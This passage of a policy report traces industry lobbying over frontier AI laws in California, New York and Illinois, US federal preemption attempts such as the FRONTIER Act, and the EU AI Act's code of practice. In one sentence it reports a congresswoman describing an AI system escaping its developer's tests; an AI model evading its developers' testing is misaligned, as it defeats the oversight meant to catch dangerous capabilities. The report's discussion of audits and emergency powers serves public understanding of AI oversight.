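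But Hochul's version was stricter in some ways. It created an oversight office funded by developers, required them to disclose their owners, and added regular reports on risks from models that companies use internally.

Hochul may have cut the bill because of industry pressure or because she wanted to match California's law. These motives are hard to separate because companies had been arguing that states should not adopt different rules. Trade associations failed to get a veto, but the final law had fines a tenth as large and no release ban.

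### The audit requirement

All three states considered compulsory audits, but what auditors would check varied considerably.

| Bill | What the auditor would check | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | All the developer's safety duties, including reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | 2026 | Vetoed with the bill |
| RAISE, March 2025 | All the developer's safety duties, including adequate safeguards | 90 days after enactment | Deleted before the legislature passed the bill |
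| SB 53, mid-2025 | Whether the developer kept its safety promises | 2030 | Deleted in late August |
| SB 315, 2026 | Compliance with the law's framework requirements | 2028 | Became law |

New York's audit requirement was already missing from the bill that passed in June 2025. Hochul rewrote the bill months later, so lobbying her did not remove the audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is wrong to say that New York passed the requirement and then stripped it after heavy industry influence.

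The Illinois Senate introduced the final form of SB 315 in May 2026 as part of a package of eight AI bills. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of the bill (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*), and both had hired lobbyists in the state capital (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*). The American Innovators Network and TechNet, another trade association, objected to the bill's audit requirements. According to NYU Stern, so did NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which argued that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards yet.

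Some of that criticism improved the bill. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then required auditors to have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called the audits an expensive burden on start-ups, but the audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His stronger point was that small companies that adapt large open models could count as frontier developers, because the law includes the computing power used to train the original model. Such a company might have to publish a short report and disclose incidents, but would not need an audit. The network continued to oppose the bill after small companies had been exempted from the requirement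 it criticised most, which suggests that protecting today's start-ups was not its only reason. Kudon also argued that more companies would soon pass $500 million, which fits an investor's concern for start-ups that expect to grow.

NYU Stern responded to the shortage of auditors by saying that companies would have until 2028 and that the audit was modest. If a developer's framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before staff use it, an auditor can check the dates of the tests. But if the framework says only that the company "may" consult outside experts, the auditor has nothing to check. A developer also cannot fail the audit for choosing weak safeguards, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have had to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

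### Concessions in Illinois and the SB 3444 liability bill

Legislators made several concessions before the Senate vote. They moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028, added protections for confidential information and stated that the bill created no civil liability. Other amendments increased developers' duties by requiring fees, disclosure statements and more detailed frameworks. Schweikert attributes the amendments as a group to requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wanted regulation. We cannot tell which of them asked for the delay.

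SB 315 creates no new liability, but it leaves existing liability in place. In April 2026, OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Under SB 3444, victims of a catastrophe caused by ordinary carelessness could have lost a claim that they would still have under SB 315.

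OpenAI's position on SB 3444 fits the prediction that large developers will accept disclosure rules in return for legal protection, but Anthropic's does not. When OpenAI backed SB 315 in May, its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said that state laws could create "a de facto nationwide approach" while Congress failed to act. That is a sensible reason to support matching state laws, but it doesn't justify taking away victims' right to sue.

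Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, had also given up a stricter bill, which Anthropic supported and which would have required companies to protect children who use chatbots. Moore reports that Edly-Allen changed course because of "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations, but does not identify whose they were. SB 315 replaced a broader proposal, though it was also a gain for supporters of audits.

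### Why the Illinois audit survived

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives the House vote as 110 to 0. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

Support from two leading developers probably helped. When trade associations claimed that audits were impractical, legislators could point out that two companies subject to the audits were willing to undergo them. OpenAI's position had changed the most since 2025, when it was asking California for a way around SB 53. Both companies already published safety frameworks, so they may have expected an audit to be easier for them than for a rival with poor records.

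The evidence of danger had also changed. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Trade associations could hardly dismiss the companies' own published findings as scaremongering by outsiders. Critics of the tobacco industry had needed stolen papers and lawsuits to get comparable admissions. But Edly-Allen gave a simpler reason for the audit, that the state needed "outside reporting rather than reporting from within", and legislators could have reached that view without Wisor's testimony.

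Illinois also had less to decide because California and New York had already settled the definitions, thresholds and fines. Accepting audits therefore meant adding one requirement to a familiar law. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of the companies' support from the effects of these other changes.

### Changes that lobbying can claim

The table applies the four-step test to the main changes. "Request" means a public or documented request from before the decision.

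| Change | Request | Evidence of cause | Credit to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 lost its new regulator and perjury clause | Anthropic and a16z | Wiener credited Anthropic and others | Strong |
| Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | The US Chamber and others | His stated reasons mostly differed, but he later signed a weaker bill | Probable, shared with members of Congress |
| SB 53 omitted liability | OpenAI and investors had opposed SB 1047 | The veto and the expert report both pointed that way | Indirect |
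| SB 53 lost its audits | None documented | Companies were lobbying Wiener's office at the time | Plausible |
| RAISE lost its audits | None documented | Legislators had consulted companies on drafts | Unknown |
| RAISE lost its release ban and most of its fines | Trade associations wanted a veto | Hochul acted after lobbying but copied California | Probable, but partial |
| SB 315 delayed its main duties to 2028 | Anthropic was one of four sources of amendments | No source ties the delay to one of them | Shared |
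| SB 315 kept its audits | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill | Legislators overruled the trade associations | Probable, for the two labs |

Newsom vetoed the bill that Anthropic had succeeded in changing in 2024, but much of Anthropic's proposal survived in three state laws. These laws leave developers to write their own frameworks and fine them mainly for failing to publish, report honestly or keep their promises. The expert group or others advising the same legislators may deserve some of the credit.

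The victories against audit requirements have been less durable. Whoever persuaded California's legislators to delete an audit requirement that would have started in 2030 gained nothing, because Illinois now requires audits from 2028 and largely the same companies operate in both states. Companies gained more from New York's deletion, which delayed compulsory audits by nearly two years. They would have begun around March 2026 if Hochul had signed the March 2025 version of the bill that December. A lab that releases a new model every four months could release five during the delay without a compulsory audit.

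## The attempt to override state laws from Washington

A single federal statute can override the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so companies that dislike state rules have good reason to lobby Congress. They have mainly argued that a patchwork of fifty sets of rules would cost too much to follow and that the country needs one set. By December 2026, Congress had not passed any form of preemption. Supporters of preemption at first offered no federal safety rules in exchange, but by then they were offering audits and a power to suspend dangerous models.

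### Two defeats in 2025

The first attempt was a clause in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It would not have replaced the state laws with federal safety rules. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House in March for a federal framework that would relieve them of state laws. Lobbyists acting for Microsoft supported the clause, and Anthropic opposed it.

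In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the plan. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it, saying it would let technology companies keep exploiting children. On July 1 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once the deal collapsed.

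President Trump revived the idea in November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of a patchwork of state laws (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped it in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. This version also lacked agreed federal rules to replace the state ones.

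### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, he signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to restrict broadband grants to states with laws the administration disliked, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, and Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that Trump did not claim to do so in the order. He could only use it to start lawsuits, attach conditions to funding and ask agencies to reinterpret existing statutes.

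The Justice Department established the task force on January 9, 2026. The Commerce Department was supposed to list the most onerous state laws by March, and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) expected the department to target bias testing, impact assessments and transparency rules. The order exempted child-safety laws. Within eight days of the order, 23 state attorneys general had told the Federal Communications Commission that it had no authority to override state AI rules, according to Introl's *Trump Orders DOJ to Sue States Over AI Laws, Threatens Federal Funding*.

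The order did not stop states from legislating on frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026. That same month, the sponsors of a federal bill were still writing a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. They would have had little need for it if lawsuits or funding threats had already defeated those laws. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but that effect would leave little evidence.

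### The June 2026 draft

Outside the budget process, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass preemption without Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Ted Lieu and Sam Liccardo, two California Democrats open to a deal, balked at the preemption requirements, according to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed to be his partner. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), she wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had motivated her.

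On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization, every six months. These auditors would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors check only whether a company complies with the law's framework requirements. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have run the system as a separate agency.

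In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the bill would have "federalized" the three frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' account.

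Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the clause would reach much further than those three laws. Courts often look at what a state law does and ignore how legislators labelled it. California once banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, if a state required chatbots to protect children and companies could comply only by changing how they train their models, a court could treat the requirement as regulating development. Bullock also expected the clause to displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

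Safety groups mostly opposed the trade. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing state floor into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. His main concern was that it would prevent laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks might be more obvious.

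### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks, but would still let them protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The preemption in the June draft would have ended after three years, but the summary gives no expiry date for the preemption in the new bill.

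The bill also offered more in exchange, including a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Developers who disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. The bill would also count the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody had been hurt, which the final New York and Illinois laws do not.

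Developers would also gain something from these emergency powers, because the bill makes them the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company whose model was restricted would get written reasons, an expedited hearing and a right of appeal.

The duties would depend on a company's size:

| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
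| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new models and on incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework and annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

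The spending tests address much of the complaint about start-ups, and Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, praised the bill for leaving smaller innovators alone. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes. That would protect small companies, but if dangerous models become cheaper to train, the law could fail to cover them.

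Several critics of the June draft welcomed the later bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of quotations from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office chose the quotations, but many of them also included requests for changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and had no channel for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called its best-thought-out provision.

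AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, the government would have had until the end of June to write licensing rules. If the first verifier had then been licensed six months later, the largest developers would have had another year to hire one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The most demanding checks could therefore have started at the end of 2028. If the bill had overridden state laws immediately, Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never have begun. The bill's simpler annual audit might have filled some of the gap. Congress left a similar gap when it overrode Vermont's food-labelling law.

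### The Senate talks and the November revision

By September, Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing an even larger exchange, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their bill would override state AI laws, but it would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. These terms came from aides and a lobbyist, and the senators had not published any text. In little more than a year, Cruz had gone from proposing a moratorium with no federal safety rules to negotiating over a power to stop releases.

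On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would keep stronger state laws in place, making the federal rules a minimum. The same day, a different bipartisan group published its own plan (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Attempt | State laws displaced | Offered in return | Result |
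|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, mid-2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years and later five | No federal safety rules | Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | State AI laws | No agreed federal rules | Republican leaders dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | A promise of a federal framework | States kept legislating |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits | Sponsors revised it |
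| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier transparency, audit and reporting laws | The same duties plus emergency orders | Sponsors revised it |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and power to block releases | No text by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Federal minimum standards | Pending |

### Why preemption became more expensive

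State officials, child-safety campaigners and Republican opponents of preemption were all active by mid-2025. The AI incidents and midterm elections of 2026 came too late to explain the defeats of 2025.

Of these, the split among Republicans probably mattered most. Republicans controlled the Senate, and a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so Democrats could not have removed the moratorium by themselves. State officials made the split more likely, because Republican senators could hardly dismiss objections from 17 Republican governors as hostility to business.

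Child-safety groups had a clearer effect on which state laws Congress would leave alone. The December order exempted child-safety laws, and so did the FRONTIER Act after critics complained about the June draft. Bullock thought it made no political sense to override laws with such powerful supporters in exchange for a bill that contained no child-safety rules.

Incidents are a better explanation for what happened in 2026. Trahan herself connects her support for a deal to Mythos. In September she and nine other House members, three of them Republicans, cited the attack on Hugging Face, called recent incidents "warning shots" and urged their leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But that attack probably came too late to explain the emergency powers in the July bill, since one of the sponsors, Erin Houchin,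 described an AI system escaping its developer's tests "just this week" when they introduced it. The government's improvised action against Anthropic in June is the more likely cause of those powers.

Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so they would probably have had to offer a concession even without the incidents. The incidents gave them a reason to offer safety rules and gave Trahan a reason to accept preemption.

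The Democrats' victory is the most likely explanation for the November change, which came about two weeks after the election. With her party due to control the House in January, Trahan had less need to give up state laws to get a hearing for her bill. Safety groups, which had been asking for a floor since June, may also have contributed, as may the backlash Anthropic faced in October over a draft that displaced some state laws.

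### Testing the patchwork argument

The three frontier laws are too similar to be a good example of a patchwork. They use the same compute threshold and nearly the same definitions, and Bullock describes their transparency rules as substantially identical. Most of the remaining differences, such as the reporting deadlines, are matters of degree, though only Illinois requires an audit. A developer could meet most of the laws' requirements by writing one framework, reporting within the shortest deadline and hiring one auditor.

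AEI's highest estimate for New York is $562,000 in the first year. Even at that rate, a company with $500 million in revenue that did all the work separately for each of the three states would spend about $1.7 million, or 0.3% of its revenue. In practice, much of the work would overlap.

Counts of state AI bills can overstate the burden on developers. States have debated thousands of bills and enacted hundreds, but most of the laws, such as those that set up study committees or address school curricula, contain no mandates for companies that develop or use AI, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

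The argument is stronger as a prediction. Fifty separate laws at $562,000 each would cost $28 million a year, which is 5.6% of revenue for the company with $500 million in revenue but only 0.3% for one with $10 billion. Companies also couldn't comply with every state's law by following the strictest one if two states made contradictory demands, such as when one requires a developer to publish test results that another requires it to keep secret. Outside frontier safety, state laws already vary more. California requires summaries of training data, Colorado regulates automated decisions, and several states have their own chatbot rules.

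So far, though, states have mostly copied one another's laws. The threat of preemption may have encouraged this, in which case warnings about a patchwork of state laws helped to prevent one.

### The case for one national rule

The best reasons for a federal law concern the quality of audits more than compliance costs. Illinois's law gives little detail about how auditors must work, and developers choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, and doubts that a state government has the expertise to prevent it. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for their work.

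According to Bullock, xAI complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set minimum requirements for a framework's contents.

Frontier AI may also need much stricter regulation within a few years for national security reasons. Only the federal government could realistically manage that, and it cannot hire experts and learn how to regulate the technology in a few days during an emergency. A modest federal law passed now would give it time to practise. Federal law also has a democratic argument in its favour, since people in the other 47 states cannot vote for the legislators in California, New York and Illinois whose laws shape the models they use.

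These arguments strongly support federal regulation, but their support for a ceiling on state laws is much weaker. Washington could license auditors and build expertise while leaving stronger state laws in place, and only uniformity requires removing them. Bullock thought it would be reasonable to replace state audit, transparency and reporting laws with robust federal versions. He worried more about locking in the rules of 2026, since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. The three state laws already contain clauses on equivalent federal standards, which offer another way to reduce duplication.

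### Competition with China

Officials often combine the patchwork argument with a warning about China. When Trump demanded one federal standard in November 2025, he said China would otherwise easily catch up in AI. The order he signed the next month called for "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework", as Baker Botts quotes it.

The patchwork argument and the China argument support different policies. The patchwork argument is about uniformity, so anyone who makes it should prefer one strict national law to three lighter but differing state laws. The China argument is about speed and favours light rules from any level of government. David Sacks opposed Amodei's plan even though it called for a federal law, so his objection cannot be only to differences between states.

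The China argument counts against a state law only if the law noticeably slows American developers. None of the three laws lets a state hold back a model, and even the highest estimate for New York's paperwork is about a year's work for one and a half employees, which is trivial for a leading lab. The argument is much stronger against rules that delay training or release, because American labs may have only a short lead over foreign rivals, and a 90-day suspension could use up much of it. But the proposals that would allow such a suspension are the federal bills, including some that would override state laws.

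Houchin used competition to argue for regulation, saying in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that innovation and guardrails "are both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries." The argument has some merit, since a theft of model weights could give a rival government years of American research.

### Executive action on frontier models

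While trying to remove state rules, the administration began making its own decisions about frontier models. An executive order in early June 2026 set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government could get access up to 30 days early and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

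On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, including Fable 5. Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models for everyone until July 1. No state law on frontier AI allows anything so severe. Bullock didn't take a position on whether the danger justified the decision, but criticised the government for improvising its legal authority and denying the company due process.

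The episode weakens the claim that removing state laws would give developers one predictable set of rules. Anthropic could read California's requirements months before they applied, but it had little warning that Washington would force a product off the market. A developer worried about uncertainty could be considerably better off under a federal statute that required written findings and allowed appeals, even if its duties were stricter.

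### Whether pledges replaced law

On September 29, leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits. Voluntary promises can make a law seem unnecessary. OpenAI relied partly on earlier pledges in its 2024 letter against SB 1047, but California's legislature passed the bill anyway.

Work on legislation has continued since the 2026 accord, which allowed for later legislation. Two House groups published new proposals seven weeks after the accord, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a binding federal law at the end of November, although his company was among those that had promised to hire auditors.

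The accord could still have slowed Congress down. Cruz had said in September that his committee might formally consider a bill, and we cannot know how quickly the senators would have moved without the accord. Better evidence that the accord displaced legislation would be an official or a company citing it as a reason to reject a bill, or sponsors removing an audit requirement because companies had promised audits voluntarily.

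The promised audits could also make legislation easier. If six of the largest companies can find auditors by the end of December, trade associations will have a harder time arguing in Congress, as they did in Illinois, that auditors are lacking.

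## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union already had a law covering its whole market while Congress was still negotiating over a national one. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including American companies. The Act's history is better documented than that of most American bills. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has released lobbying papers and meeting records in response to journalists' requests, and Germany publishes lobbying papers in a public register.

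### How the Act treats general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring people or grading students, and the rules for them affect businesses of every kind. Far fewer companies develop general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks. Each of these developers must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

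The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold. Unlike the American state laws, the Act has no revenue test, so a well-funded European start-up could face the same duties as Google.

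The Act gives little detail on how much testing is enough, and the voluntary code of practice fills this in. A company that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

### OpenAI's requests in 2022

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. By 2022 legislators were considering whether to treat them all as high-risk. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials that June, and in September the company argued against the idea in a seven-page paper that Time magazine later obtained. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compared OpenAI's paper with the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. Parliament then negotiated with national governments for another six months, so the table adds the final 2024 Act.

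| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Accepted, with separate duties for "foundation models" | Accepted, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if its output could pass for human work | Dropped | Dropped, though developers must mark AI-generated content |
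| Exempt uses that only assist people, such as drafting job descriptions | Exemption added | Exemption kept, except for systems that profile people |

OpenAI also wanted to update systems for safety reasons without a lengthy new assessment. The Act still requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, unless the provider planned the change and had it assessed at the start. That exception was already in the 2021 proposal, so it did not result from OpenAI's request.

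The match on the other three requests is close. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Microsoft and Google had already made the main argument, that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that put a model to a risky use, so OpenAI deserves only part of the credit.

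How far OpenAI succeeded also depends on what the outcome is compared with. It avoided the high-risk label but ended up with duties that the 2021 proposal would not have imposed. Legislators were unlikely to leave general-purpose models out of the law once ChatGPT came out, two months after the paper. OpenAI told Time that it supported creating a separate category for these models.

### The push for self-regulation in 2023

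In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed removing binding rules for the models themselves. Two start-ups developing their own models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were lobbying against the rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes the governments' position as a U-turn under pressure from domestic AI companies.

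France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, as Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* explains. Under the proposal, binding law would cover only the uses of AI.

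This was a serious threat to the Act. A law normally needs the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and these three represented nearly half of it. They needed only one more country to block the whole Act.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept stricter duties for stronger models but weakened the rules overall. The final deal, reached in December after a 36-hour negotiation, contained binding duties and fines, so the three governments lost on the main point. They did get a code, but as a way to comply with the law, not as a replacement for it. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. That gap resembles the governments' request for no initial penalties, but that does not prove their paper caused it.

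### Who had access to the code's drafters

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but model developers also got their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, argues that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. Both groups campaign against corporate influence and based the report on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers.

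The main count comes from a reported list of organisations invited to the developers' workshops. Fifteen were American companies, nearly half of the total, which implies a little over 30 invitations. About 350 other organisations had no access. The count covers only invitations, so it doesn't show who attended, who spoke or whose advice the drafters took.

Developers made up about 8% of the participating organisations, and Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that they were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". But the other participants had much less chance to speak. Before the main meetings, they submitted questions through an app and voted on one another's. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, usually considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that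 only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published their report. It had already said in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that developers should have a chance to discuss the code separately because they were the main companies it addressed. That is a good reason to consult them closely, since drafters need to know whether a proposed test is technically possible. But it does not explain why other participants never received the workshop minutes, which officials had promised to share, according to the report's sources.

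The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who helped run the process, according to Euronews (2025). One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS, a think tank in the same consortium. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. The consultants mostly organised meetings, though they also summarised the written comments that reached the drafters.

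### What changed between drafts

The lobbying papers are better evidence of influence than the list of invitations, because we can compare the companies' requests with the next draft. The second draft, from December 2024, separated systemic risks, which companies had to assess, from additional risks that they could consider. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional group. The third draft, from March 2025, made that change.

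| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Companies must assess it | Optional |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Companies must investigate it | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |
| Nuclear risks and loss of human control | Companies must assess them | Companies must assess them |

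Legislators who had negotiated the Act protested in a *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. They wrote that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention" of the deal. The final code partly addressed their objection. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also directs companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

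Companies therefore had more success contesting the rules on discrimination and copyright than those on catastrophic risks. They may have cared less about the rules on catastrophes. A source at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Copyright rules could limit the data that developers train on, whereas most leading developers already tested whether their models could help with weapons.

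The final code still requires outside testing, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception deals with the shortage of auditors that trade associations later complained about in Illinois. It could also become a loophole if companies make little effort to find evaluators, although the code requires them to advertise.

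The code may also have weakened parts of the Act unrelated to catastrophes. A member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman that the code seemed to excuse developers from recording some of the energy data that the Act requires. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the code was adequate as a whole, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry.

### Who signed the code

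Companies could bargain over the code because it would be nearly useless if they all refused to sign. One civil society participant said the drafters wanted to give developers "enough to get them to sign". Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation.

The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. Meta, Google and OpenAI wanted to study it first, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had signed by August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed. OpenAI later cited the code when it asked California to exempt signatories from state rules.

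Weatherbed, in *Meta snubs the EU’s voluntary AI guidelines*, reports that Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Any concessions the drafters made to win Meta's signature therefore failed, though they may have helped to win Google's. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. This fits the other evidence that copyright worried developers more than catastrophic risk did.

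### The campaign to stop the clock

A week before the code came out, dozens of European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, a delay that would cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 signatories, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and Ravensburger. Mistral signed, but none of the leading American developers did.

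The companies said they supported regulation but faced "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations". They pointed out that the code was still missing with only a month to go. Poland had already suggested a pause, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil society groups opposed any delay.

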